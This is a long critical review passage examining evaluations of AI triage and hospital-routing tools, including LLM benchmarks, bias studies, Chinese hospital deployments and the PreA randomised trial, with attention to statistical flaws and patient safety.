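Liu and colleagues conclude that the best models are far behind nurses and doctors, but their results with simulated patients don't fit this conclusion. GPT-5 scored 73.1% on the longer list of departments and 81.6% on the shorter one, while nurses scored 69.1% and doctors 82.1%. The results table gives nurses and doctors one score each, not one per list, so it's unclear which of GPT-5's scores should be compared with theirs.

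The human scores are also very uncertain. Two doctors, two nurses and two laypeople each questioned about 30 simulated patients. One nurse was right 64% of the time and the other 74%. An average from so few conversations could easily be off by 12 points in either direction, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5 is better or worse than a typical nurse.

The paper's scores on finished conversations are also inconsistent. The appendix reports 85.1% for both doctors, and 85.1% and 89.4% for the nurses. The nurses' average is 87.2%, which the main table gives as the doctors' score, so the two groups seem to have been swapped. The appendix reports 63.8% and 76.6% for the laypeople, which doesn't match the 55.2% in the table. All these percentages fit a test of 47 conversations, but the paper reports 31.

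Liu and colleagues also suggest that people tire while models do not, because some participants became less accurate as they went on. Nurses may well tire on a long shift, but this test is weak evidence of it. One of the doctors spent an average of 1.25 minutes on each patient, and so finished the whole test in less than 40 minutes. The chart also averages results over about three patients at a time, so a single mistake can move an average by 33 percentage points.

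A bigger limitation is the choice of cases. The researchers dropped 1,140 of the 2,000 medical records, apparently because the two physicians chose different departments. Those patients are probably the hardest to route, and a hospital can't turn them away. If GPT-5 were right for half of them, its accuracy over all 2,000 would be about 60% rather than 73%. But two departments might both be suitable for many of these patients, and a test that accepts only one answer would then be too strict.

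As with BRIDGE, neither hospital's list includes an emergency department, so the benchmark can't measure missed emergencies.

### When the medical history misleads the model

*Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models*, a study by researchers at West China Hospital in Chengdu and other institutions, tested GPT-4o with vignettes instead of conversations. Physicians rewrote published case reports to resemble what a patient would say at registration, including current symptoms, past illnesses and earlier treatment. The researchers gave GPT-4o each of the 264 scenarios three times in April and May 2024, and it chose a suitable department 92.6% of the time.

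GPT-4o scored only 74% on Liu and colleagues' finished conversations. The marking probably explains part of the difference. In the West China study, two physicians read and judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements. This is fairer when a patient could reasonably go to either of two clinics, but seeing the model's answer first may have swayed the physicians.

Among the nine departments with published results, accuracy was highest in ophthalmology (100%) and lowest in dermatology (79.6%). According to the researchers, dermatology scored low because a doctor identifies a rash by its colour, shape and size, which a written description conveys badly. Dermatology's score also varied between 74% and 84% over the three runs with the same patients and prompt.

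The physicians blamed 43% of the errors on too much attention to the patient's medical history. One patient who had once had cancer at the top of the stomach was drowsy and had hallucinations before falling asleep, and GPT-4o recommended gastrointestinal surgery. A model given only the current complaint can't make this mistake, but it also can't take account of an old illness that has come back.

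The study's figures are inconsistent. The percentages for the nine departments imply at least 310 scenarios and 92 wrong answers, but the whole study had only 264 scenarios, and its overall accuracy of 92.6% implies about 58 wrong answers. The researchers may have counted some scenarios under more than one department. The published prompt lists 28 departments but omits orthopaedics, although the test included orthopaedic patients. GPT-4o could route those patients correctly only by naming a department outside the list, which the researchers treat as a fault.

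The same study proposes a kiosk that would check urgency before choosing a department. Patients would enter measurements such as blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and the kiosk would calculate a score from them and alert staff if abnormal results made it high. In a test with 1,854 sets of measurements, GPT-4-Turbo calculated the score correctly for 64% of them at first and for 100% when the prompt set out the rules in full. Ordinary code could calculate it just as well. The kiosk would be safer than routing from text alone, but a boy with testicular torsion may have normal blood pressure and temperature, so somebody would still need to ask him the right question.

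### Dividing the work between several agents

*Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty* tested a system that divides routing among three language-model agents. One turns the patient's words into a standard medical history, one looks for gaps and asks questions, and one chooses a main department and a subdepartment. Over four rounds with a simulated patient, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.2% for nine main departments and from 66.6% to 73.9% for 62 subdepartments. The subdepartment gain is the same size as GPT-5's in the outpatient referral benchmark, so seven points may be a reasonable guess at how much a good system can gain from questioning a simulated patient.

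Written rules guide the questions and the choice of department. Staff can edit a rule without retraining a model, which makes the system easier to adapt to another hospital. But some of the rules are worrying. One discourages questions about the exact location and severity of pain, on the grounds that the system's job is to route patients, not diagnose them. Yet these details can distinguish an emergency from a minor complaint.

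Another rule sends patients to neurology if they have a sudden severe headache and vomiting but no injury. Those symptoms are typical of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. The paper's own marking guide lists neurosurgery as the best department for such a bleed. Either department could eventually be right, but the patient needs an ambulance first.

The researchers also tried to show which parts of the system matter by removing them one at a time. They selected 258 cases that the full system got wrong in the first round and right in the fourth, so its accuracy was guaranteed to rise from 0% to 100%. A version without the written rules reached only 45.3%. The rules may still be useful, but a fair test would compare the versions on cases chosen without looking at the full system's answers.

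### Changing one detail

The case of the patient with the old stomach cancer suggests testing a model by giving it the same symptoms with and without an old diagnosis and seeing whether the department changes. The best experiments of this kind have so far been on acuity triage.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study in which Philip Jarrett and colleagues used records from two American emergency departments. They paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later got worse. They then asked three open-source language models whom to treat first. With neutral records, all three picked the patient who would get worse well over half the time. The researchers then added details to the records, such as age, a psychiatric history or frequent visits to the emergency department.

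*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient who would get worse as a frequent visitor turned a model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

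This design is stronger than most because it checks the models' answers against what happened to real patients. Without those outcomes, it would be hard to tell whether a changed answer was a mistake, since a psychiatric history can be medically relevant. But if a model moves a patient down the queue shortly before that patient gets worse, the change was a mistake.

The researchers also compared neutral and stigmatising wording, and the stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, some of the phrases differ in medical facts as well as tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second describes a patient who injected heroin that day, which should probably raise a model's estimate of the risk of infection or overdose, so moving the patient down the queue is hard to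 defend. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the facts.

Other experiments in 2026 also found that small changes to a record can affect a model's decision. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a single stigmatising sentence in a clinical note shifted the decisions of nine models, often towards less aggressive care. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) added 32 kinds of patient detail to emergency cases, each in a positive and a negative form, and found discriminatory behaviour. The evidence on race is mixed. Jarrett's team found no consistent harm, but in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) reported biases when they looked at sex and race together.

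A routing tool that reads only a patient's typed complaint is less exposed to this problem, since few people describe themselves as frequent visitors. The risk grows if a hospital connects the tool to its medical records. The hospital could easily test for this by running the same complaints with and without the records and having a clinician review every case in which the advice changed.

The results of changing a patient's sex are harder to interpret, because some differences in how a tool treats the sexes are right. Lower abdominal pain, for example, should prompt a question about pregnancy in a young woman and about the testicles in a teenage boy. A difference is a fault if it makes the advice less suitable for one sex, such as telling a woman with a probable heart attack to wait when a man with the same symptoms would get an ambulance. *AI Symptom Checkers Show Sex Bias in Emergency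 Triage* (Yesil, 2026) describes an audit of three consumer tools, Ada, Isabel and Docus. For identical symptoms, including those of a heart attack, the tools sometimes gave men and women different advice about urgency.

### Urgency advice from consumer chatbots

Many people now ask a general chatbot for advice before they contact a hospital. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York ran soon afterwards. They tested the chatbot's advice on how urgently patients need care, using 60 vignettes written by clinicians. They presented each vignette under 16 sets of conditions, which produced 960 answers.

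The chatbot under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), it recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed cases of diabetic ketoacidosis and early respiratory failure. It also sent about 65% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor (DHInsights, 2026). A badly set threshold would mainly cause one of these errors, so the chatbot seems to have had trouble telling emergencies from non-urgent cases.

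In one respiratory case, ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. A test that gives credit for good medical reasoning could miss this failure, and a patient may read only the final advice. Tests of routing systems should therefore score the advice the patient would follow.

When the wording of a case played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high, which would raise a 10% chance of such advice to about 57%. A parent may write "probably just a stomach bug" about a vomiting child in the early stages of diabetic ketoacidosis. A safe system should give more weight to the vomiting than to the parent's guess.

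The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender, but with only 60 vignettes they could have missed a modest one. The 52% does not estimate how often ChatGPT Health fails in everyday use, because the test was designed to stress it and the mix of emergencies may differ from what users bring. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists children's care and languages other than English among the topics for later work, so these results provide little evidence about a Chinese children's hospital.

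*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* had much better results. Six language models chose the right level of urgency in 89.1% of their answers on 50 urological vignettes. They generally recognised the emergencies, and more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. But half the patients in the vignettes needed immediate emergency care, a far larger share than one would expect at a booking desk. The models would probably score lower there, because most of the patients would come from the groups they found harder to tell apart.

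### What simulated patients leave out

Simulated patients can be given more information than real patients have. In a sample record from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, another hospital has already recorded the heart rhythm of a 57-year-old man with palpitations, diagnosed atrial fibrillation and recommended a procedure. The program that plays him receives this history, so the routing model could get the diagnosis by asking about earlier tests. This resembles the leaks in stored records, except that the model has to ask for the diagnosis.

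Simulated patients can also leave out vital information. Liu and colleagues publish a conversation in which a simulated patient has had chest tightness on exertion for two weeks. The underlying record says the attacks had become more frequent over the last three days, but the patient didn't mention this and the simulated doctor didn't ask. The physician who reviewed the conversation noticed the omission, but Liu and colleagues class it as a minor issue. The omission probably wouldn't affect the choice of cardiology. But chest tightness that is becoming more frequent can be a warning of a heart attack, so knowing about the change could determine whether the patient waits for an appointment or goes to hospital immediately.

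In *Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty*, a language model filled gaps in many of the records before another program played the patient. The invented details were meant to be medically plausible and to fit the rest of the record, so they may have made the cases tidier than real ones, because real patients' accounts often include something irrelevant or contradictory.

Real patients also misunderstand questions, guess at dates and stop replying when a chat goes on too long. In principle, a simulator could imitate all of this, and could also play a boy with testicular torsion who mentions the pain in his testicle only if asked directly. Researchers could then measure how many systems ask about it, which would be more useful than another average accuracy score.

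Checking that such a simulator is realistic would require comparing it with real patients. Liu and colleagues instead compared theirs with three physicians who played patients in 30 cases, looking at the length, confidence and consistency of the answers and the number of questions needed. GPT-4o came closest to the physicians. But physicians know which symptoms matter, so they are poor stand-ins for a frightened parent or somebody who has never heard of atrial fibrillation.

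Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test is real-world triage, where he thinks clinicians still do better. Results on real cases suggest that his caution about simulations is justified. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used data from 16,107 real walk-in visits. The models' kappa for choosing between the emergency department and urgent care was 0.30 or less, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their answers varied in 23% of the cases that the researchers repeated.

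## Two hospitals that put routing tools into use

Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai and Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center, which both treat mostly children, each reported fewer booking problems after patients began using a routing tool. Xinhua's researchers also tested their tool on stored records and against nurses, and its performance looked quite different in those two tests and in real use.

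### Making records look like patients' speech

*Evolution of the “Internet Plus Health Care” Mode Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* draws on records of Xinhua's 1,178,694 outpatient visits in 2021. The researchers removed records of routine business, such as health checks, COVID-19 tests and repeat prescriptions, and another 371,560 records that contained no symptom they could extract. This left 395,790 records from 79 departments. They trained a version of BERT on 98% of these and kept two sets of 3,957 for testing.

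The program first picks out symptoms and body parts from the text. It then converts them into standard medical terms, so that "I feel pain in my head" becomes "headache", and uses these terms with the patient's age and sex to choose a department. The first step is much less reliable on patients' own words. When the program picked out a symptom, it was right 84% of the time in hospital records but 61% of the time in conversations from an online consultation service.

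Records also contain more symptoms than patients mention, with a median of four in the records and one in patients' spoken descriptions. The researchers therefore deleted symptoms from the records at random. They kept each symptom the patient had with a probability of 50%, and any other symptom, such as one the patient denied having, with a probability of 20%. A record that reads "fever, cough, sore throat, vomiting, no rash" might become "cough, vomiting".

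Thinning takes little effort and makes a test more realistic, but not fully realistic. A record with four symptoms still has two left on average, both in the doctor's words. Patients also don't leave things out at random. A teenage boy with testicular torsion may leave out the most important detail, the pain in his testicle.

The researchers found that at least a quarter of patients' spoken descriptions contained no symptom, but the tests excluded records without one. The program was therefore not tested on some of the patients who are hardest to route.

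The 89.45% accuracy reported in the abstract is top-3 accuracy on thinned records. Top-1 accuracy was 75.82%, so the first suggestion was wrong for about one record in four. This is still a good result with 79 departments to choose from.

The paper's accuracy table is hard to interpret. As labelled, a program trained on full records scored 89.82% on thinned ones, while a program trained on thinned records scored only 75.82% on them. Practice on thinned text would then have made the program 14 points worse at reading it. The researchers probably swapped the labels for the training and test data. With the labels the other way round, top-1 accuracy on the first test set makes more sense:

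| Program trained on | Tested on full records | Tested on thinned records |
|---|---|---|
| Full records | 90.79% | 72.01% |
| Thinned records | 89.82% | 75.82% |

The 75.82% means the same thing under either reading. If the labels were swapped, a program trained on full records loses about 19 points when it has fewer symptoms, and training on thinned records recovers only four of those points. A hospital that tested such a program only on full records would expect 91% accuracy and could get much less in practice.

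### Six days beside the nurses

In late February and early March 2023, the researchers compared the program with nurses at Xinhua's consultation desk. The nurses spoke to the patients and named up to three departments for each. Staff then rephrased what each patient had said and entered it into the program. Two general practitioners judged the suggestions without knowing which were the program's, and a third settled disagreements. The final comparison covered 306 patients.

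| | Nurses | Program |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion judged precise | 92.1% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy, all patients | 98.0% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy, children | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy, adults | 96.6% | 89.3% |
| Recall@3 | 52.7% | 62.3% |
| Average time | 14.3 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

Accuracy here means the share of suggested departments that were correct, so the program's suggestions were wrong about four times as often as the nurses'. The ratio was about three to one for adults and ten to one for children. Among 157 children, the percentages correspond to one error by the nurses and ten by the program. The paper doesn't describe those ten children or where the program sent them, so readers can't tell whether any of the errors were dangerous.

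The program did better on recall@3, the share of all correct departments that appear among the first three suggestions. Suppose gastroenterology, general surgery and infectious diseases would all be suitable for a patient. A nurse who suggests only gastroenterology has an accuracy of 100% but a recall@3 of 33%. A program that suggests gastroenterology, general surgery and dermatology scores 67% on both measures.

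The measure therefore favours longer lists. But the patient can attend only one clinic at a time, and if the list includes dermatology, she might choose the wrong one. The nurses' high accuracy and low recall suggest that they usually gave a good answer and saw no need to add others.

According to the abstract, the nurses were more accurate because the program had the harder task of naming subspecialties. But the marking removed most of this difficulty, because the general practitioners named only main departments and the program got credit for any subspecialty within them. Xinhua has 19 paediatric subspecialties, so the program could send a child to the wrong one and still be marked correct. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the program chooses among the 79 departments, which is its main selling point.

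The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, partly because only the nurses could talk to the patients. Rephrasing may have lost some details, but it may also have helped the program, since staff probably wrote more clearly than patients would have. The four-second advantage is also less impressive because staff did the typing, and a parent holding a feverish child would take longer.

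The study's exclusions are a more serious problem. Of the 787 people who came to the desk, the researchers included only 315, and later dropped nine whose case reports were incomplete. They excluded people who had no specific symptoms, had speech or language problems, were in an abnormal mental state, or had vital signs so unstable that they needed immediate treatment. They don't report how many people they excluded for each reason.

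These exclusions are understandable in a study at a busy desk, but they remove many of the patients for whom a mistake would be most dangerous. A confused patient, for example, may be having a stroke. Somebody at the desk could notice that a patient was unstable and take them out of the comparison, but a parent using the tool at home has nobody to check for this.

### A fall in cancellations

Xinhua launched the tool on WeChat, China's main messaging app, on October 27, 2022. Cai's *Artificial intelligence making our hospitals smarter and more efficient* describes how patients use it. They choose "intelligent consultation", list their symptoms and enter some personal information, and the tool links them to a department and shows them relevant experts.

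Between October 29 and December 5, 2022, patients cancelled 15,338 of 434,200 bookings, or 3.53%. In the same weeks of 2021, they cancelled 16,037 of 418,714, or 3.83%. At the 2021 rate, patients would have cancelled about 16,630 bookings in the 2022 period, roughly 1,290 more than they did.

With so many bookings, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But this is a before-and-after comparison, which can't separate the effect of the tool from the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods. One way to check whether the tool could be responsible is to work out the largest effect it could have had. If a share u of patients used it, and a share r of those users would otherwise have cancelled, then even a perfect tool could lower the overall cancellation rate by no more than

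u × r

The paper doesn't give the number of users for those weeks, but it reports 3,590 in January 2023 and 6,953 in April. At the old rate, January's users would have cancelled about 137 times. If the tool had about as many users in the weeks after launch as in January, and prevented all of these cancellations, it would explain only about a tenth of the fall.

People who don't know which department they need may cancel more often than average. But the 3,590 users could account for the whole fall in cancellations only if 36% of them would have cancelled without the tool and it prevented every one of those cancellations.

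The paper also lists an "implementation data set" of 36,683 records but doesn't explain them. If they represent the tool's users during the 38 days, the tool's largest possible effect would be much bigger. But at the old rate these users would have cancelled about 1,405 times, so the tool would still have had to prevent 92% of their cancellations to explain the fall.

This reading also fits badly with the other user numbers. It would mean about 965 users a day just after launch but 116 a day in January, although the researchers describe use as growing. The best clue is the title of an appendix to *Evolution of the “Internet Plus Health Care” Mode Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, which refers to the ages of "triage system users". The 36,683 records may therefore cover users over a longer period, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

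There are several other possible explanations. The researchers chose these weeks to avoid a COVID-19 peak, but the pandemic could still have affected the two autumns differently. Cai mentions that Xinhua was also trying out a service to help patients find their way around the hospital, and that the city was pushing hospitals to adopt several digital services. Many cancellations also have nothing to do with the choice of department, because patients find an earlier appointment, get better or can't leave work.

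Two rates a year apart also can't show how much the rate normally varies. If it often moves by 0.3 percentage points from year to year, the fall in 2022 was not unusual. Monthly rates from several earlier years would have helped, and so would a comparison with a similar hospital that had no tool. If cancellations at that hospital had fallen by 0.25 points over the same period, the best estimate of the tool's effect at Xinhua would be 0.05 points.

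### Wrong bookings in Guangzhou

The Guangzhou hospital reported a much larger improvement a few years earlier. *The Use of Smartphone-Based Triage* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that the hospital developed with Tencent and launched in October 2018. Patients or parents select symptoms and answer further questions, and the tool suggests departments. If the patient already has a diagnosis, the tool directly suggests the matching department.

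In the six months before launch, the hospital recorded 12,810 wrong registrations in 1,895,829 visits, or 0.68%. In the six months after, it recorded 2,379 in 2,017,921 visits, or 0.12%, so the rate fell by 83%.

However, patients booked only 9% to 17% of each month's visits through the tool, about 13% overall. If these patients were typical, a perfect tool would have reduced wrong registrations by only 13%. The real limit may be higher, because people who are unsure where to go are more likely to look for help. Some may also have used the tool to find a department and then booked another way. The number of searches on the tool equalled about 22% of the number of visits.

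Even so, the tool could have caused the whole fall only if this 22% included at least 83% of the people who would otherwise have booked wrongly. That seems unlikely. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients caused only 46% of booking errors. If the same was true in Guangzhou, a tool that helps patients choose could not have removed 83% of the errors.

The season may have contributed. Xie and colleagues compared April to September with October to March, and a children's hospital probably sees more coughs and fevers in winter, which are fairly easy to book with the right department. They compared the number of visits with the number in the same months a year earlier, and doing the same for wrong registrations would have accounted for the season.

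It isn't certain which months they compared. Dividing each month's visits by its daily average gives lengths of 31, 30, 31, 28, 31 and 30 days, and no six consecutive months have those lengths in that order.

The number of wrong registrations is also strangely steady. After launch, the monthly average was 396, with a standard deviation of only 17, even though visits fell from 375,458 in the third month to 236,690 in the fourth. If the error rate had stayed the same, wrong registrations would have fallen by more than a third that month, and the standard deviation would have been much larger. Either the error rate rose just as visits fell, or something is wrong with the figures.

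### Which mistakes get counted

Xie and colleagues never define a wrong registration. The hospital might have counted refunds, bookings that staff changed at the desk, or patients whom a doctor sent to another clinic, and each method would give a different number. At the Children's Hospital of Fudan University in Shanghai, where Gao and colleagues work, refunds for wrong or surplus bookings came to about 8% of all bookings, 12 times the original rate in Guangzhou. Parents in Shanghai are unlikely to choose the wrong department 12 times as often, so the two hospitals are almost certainly counting different things.

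All of these methods depend on somebody noticing the mistake. The hospital may record a wrong registration when a doctor sends a misdirected patient on to the right clinic, but the visit looks like a success if the doctor misses the problem. A hospital whose doctors are good at spotting misdirected patients may therefore appear to have more of them.

Neither hospital's measure would catch an emergency booked into the right department for the wrong day. The recorded rate can also fall even if just as many people choose the wrong department. Patients might start correcting their own bookings on their phones before staff see them, or a clinic might start treating misdirected patients instead of sending them away. A hospital could get a better estimate by linking each patient's visits and counting new patients who need a second department or emergency care for the same problem within, say, two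 weeks. This would still miss people who went to another hospital, and doctors would have to separate the mistakes from ordinary referrals.

### Newer deployments

The evaluation of the Fudan hospital's newer tool is better in one respect, because Gao and colleagues compared March to May 2025, just after the hospital added DeepSeek, with the same months of 2024. Refunds for wrong or surplus bookings fell from 8.17% to 7.76% of all bookings.

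People used the new version about 14,500 times in its first three months. The paper's percentages imply that the hospital had roughly 587,500 bookings in that period, so the tool's uses equaled about 2.5% of bookings. The table shows the same calculation for all three hospitals. The last column assumes that users were no more likely than other patients to make a mistake or cancel, and that the tool prevented every problem among them.

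| Hospital | What the hospital measured | Reported fall, percentage points | Use of the tool | Largest fall the tool could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | Cancellations | 0.30 | 0.8% of bookings | 0.03 |
| Guangzhou | Wrong registrations | 0.56 | 13% of visits | 0.09 |
| Fudan | Refunds | 0.41 | 2.5% of bookings | 0.20 |

The Fudan figure in the last column is generous, because many uses don't lead to a booking. In the year to June 2024, people used the older version about 57,400 times, and only 37% of those uses led to the booking page. That version was already running in spring 2024, and people used it about 14,350 times a quarter, almost the same rate as the new one. The comparison is therefore between two versions of a tool, and shows little about the benefit of having one. Gao and colleagues also say that several factors may have reduced refunds.

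They also report that bookings made with help from hospital staff fell from 64,102 to 28,729, and see this as a sign that more patients were using the tool. But this fall of about 35,000 is more than twice the number of times people used the new version. Most of these patients must have booked in some other way or not come at all, and total bookings fell by about 14%.

The change in phone calls is more convincing. Calls to the hospital's hotline about which department to choose or whether appointments were available fell by 31%, from 2,414 to 1,658 a month. The fall in bookings would not explain a drop this large, and with about 4,800 uses a month, the tool could plausibly have replaced about 750 calls. It probably saved staff some work. It is unknown whether parents got better or worse advice from the tool than they would have had by phone.

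Waiting times have to be checked differently, because a shorter queue also helps patients who never use the tool. Wang (2025) reports that the average wait to see a doctor at a large hospital in Wenzhou fell from 41.1 to 38.3 minutes a year after the hospital introduced a guidance system. Patient satisfaction rose from 90.0% to 92.7%.

Over the same period, however, the average consultation grew from 2.85 to 3.43 minutes and yearly visits rose from 5.07 million to 5.46 million, so doctors spent about 30% more time with patients in total. It's hard to see how better guidance could have freed that much time, even if it reduced the gaps between patients. The hospital may have added doctors or clinic hours, which could have shortened the waits even without the software. Shorter waits also don't show that more patients reached the right department.

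### A stronger study of an emergency tool

A study of acuity triage in three American emergency departments avoids some of these problems. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that estimates the risk that a patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital. It uses the chief complaint, age, sex, vital signs, existing medical problems and how the patient arrived. Within seconds, it shows the nurse a recommended urgency level from 1 to 5, with an explanation. The nurse makes the final decision.

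Nurses use the tool as part of their normal work, so its effect doesn't depend on how many patients choose to open an app. Its predictions are also easier to check than a choice of department. If the tool recommends a low level of urgency for a man who is in intensive care that evening, the hospital knows something went wrong.

The three departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before and after each launch. Short of randomising patients or hospitals, staggering the launches in this way is one of the better ways to separate a tool's effect from other changes. If a wave of flu lengthened waits everywhere one winter, it might fall after the launch at one hospital but before the launch at another, so it would be less likely to distort the overall result.

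The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of this to the tool, which suggests a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated its effect by about a fifth. The routing studies from Xinhua, Guangzhou and Fudan did not adjust their booking figures in this way.

Faster care isn't necessarily safer. With the tool, nurses put 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%. This could have meant more under-triage, but *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) reports that nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately when they had the tool. A routing study that reported only faster bookings or fewer refunds would not show whether under-triage had increased.

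The American study had no comparison group of hospitals that went without the tool throughout. The periods before and after each launch fell in different seasons, and the COVID-19 pandemic was changing demand for emergency care. Levin works for Danaher, the group that makes the tool, so has an interest in the result.

The financial estimates in particular need caution. Visits rose by 9.6%, which Levin and colleagues attribute to the time saved, although length of stay fell by only 5% after adjustment. Some of the extra patients might have come anyway as the pandemic eased. The researchers estimate that the hospitals' operating margin, their revenue minus their costs, grew by $12.6 million if most costs stay fixed when more patients arrive, but by only $0.9 million if costs rise with every visit. Both estimates include the revenue from all the extra visits, so both are too high if the tool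 was responsible for only some of them.

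## Randomised trials with patients and the public

The fall in cancellations at Xinhua could have had many causes besides the routing tool. A randomised trial rules most of these out by assigning patients to use the tool at random. If a computer picks 1,000 of 2,000 patients to use a routing program, the two groups will have similar numbers of feverish children, elderly people and people who dislike phones, and the same flu season will affect both. A large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the program. Randomisation also tends to balance factors that nobody thought to record, which researchers cannot adjust for in other kinds of study.

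No published randomised trial of routing software seems to have used as its main outcome whether patients were sent to the correct department. The closest trials measured how long consultations took, how good a reception desk's answers were, and what members of the public would do about hypothetical illnesses, so they are of limited use for judging whether the software routes patients correctly.

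### PreA, a chatbot in the waiting room

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot, at two large hospitals in western China between February and April 2025. PreA runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It questions the patient by voice or text for about three and a half minutes, then writes a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist reads the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation.

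The researchers randomised 2,138 patients and carers to use PreA on their own, use it with help from a member of staff, or not use it. The final analysis covered 2,069 of them, who saw 111 specialists in 24 medical disciplines. Doctors also received a report for each patient in the group without PreA, but it gave only the patient's age and sex.

| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
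| Doctors' rating of the report's help in coordinating care (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Patients' satisfaction (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.41 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA (confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). This is the trial's most reliable result, because the times came from hospital and platform records and the groups were similar at the start. But timing began when the patient and doctor started talking, so it excluded the doctor's reading time, which was about 15 seconds for a PreA report and four seconds for the short report. With reading time included, the reduction is about 24%.

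Patients spent longer in total, since they used the chatbot for three and a half minutes and saved little more than one. In the commentary *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) describes the saving as partly a transfer of effort from doctors to patients. This probably added little burden here, because patients of the participating doctors already waited more than half an hour on average.

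The ratings are weaker evidence. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and doctors could easily tell a full report from one with only the patient's age and sex. As Basu points out, almost any structured report would seem useful compared with the short one. He also objects to describing the rise in the coordination score, from 1.73 to 3.69, as a 113% increase. The percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same five points ran from 0 to 4, the scores would be 0.73 and 2.69, an increase of 268%.

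Tao and colleagues also report that participating doctors saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors who did not take part. The doctors were not randomly assigned to take part, so those who joined may already have been faster. A trial can avoid this problem by randomising clinicians instead of patients, as the Kenyan trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* did.

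### Why PreA's results say little about routing

The researchers recruited patients in waiting rooms, after each had booked a particular specialist, so PreA had no part in choosing the department. It could still have helped correct a wrong choice. If a boy with testicular torsion was waiting to see a gastroenterologist, for example, a good report might have prompted the doctor to examine his testicles and send him to surgery. But the trial did not measure how many patients were in the wrong clinic, or whether PreA helped doctors notice.

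Consultation length doesn't show whether patients reached the right department, because a consultation can be short when the doctor quickly understands the problem or when the doctor quickly tells the patient to book a different clinic. Basu notes that the trial also did not measure repeat visits, time to the correct diagnosis or harm to patients. Four-minute consultations are already brief, so shortening them further could make care better or worse.

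The closest thing to a test of accuracy was a comparison of PreA's reports with the doctors' notes. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases, and the reports and notes disagreed outright on history, diagnosis or tests in only 2.8% to 5.7%. In the remaining cases, the doctors had left the relevant notes blank. However, the doctors had read PreA's report before writing their notes, so their agreement does not independently confirm that PreA was right. Experts rated PreA's reports well above the doctors' notes, but that comparison included blank notes and seems to have left out the cases where the two disagreed.

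Tao and colleagues argue that doctors did not show automation bias by simply adopting PreA's suggestions. A program trained to tell the notes of PreA patients from those of other patients did little better than chance. This is mildly reassuring, but the program could have missed a few cases in which PreA misled a doctor, and even a few could matter a great deal.

The staff-assisted group had almost the same results as the group that used PreA alone, with consultations averaging 3.17 minutes. Given how much consultations varied, a true difference of more than about 20 seconds between the groups' averages is unlikely. A hospital could reasonably conclude that most patients who agree to use such a tool don't need an assistant beside them. The results don't show that the tool is safe without a clinician, because the assistants were there to help patients use it and every patient saw a specialist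 soon afterwards.

### Children in the PreA trial

Only 131 of the 2,069 participants were attending paediatric clinics, where carers used the chatbot on children's behalf. Consultations were shorter with PreA in this group too. Across all participants, those who used PreA alone rated the doctor as significantly more attentive than those who did not use it, by 0.51 points, but the difference among carers was not significant.

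The paediatric result could easily be due to the small groups, of 47 and 39 participants. Even if PreA had improved attentiveness in paediatrics by the same 0.51 points, and scores varied as much as in the whole trial, groups of this size would have shown a significant difference only about two times in three.

The trial also found no significant gain in attentiveness among people with high incomes. This result is harder to dismiss because the comparison covered 314 people, enough that it would almost certainly have detected a gain of 0.51 points. Basu treats both findings as early warnings that the benefits may be uneven. Neither finding shows whether PreA asked the right questions about a sick child.

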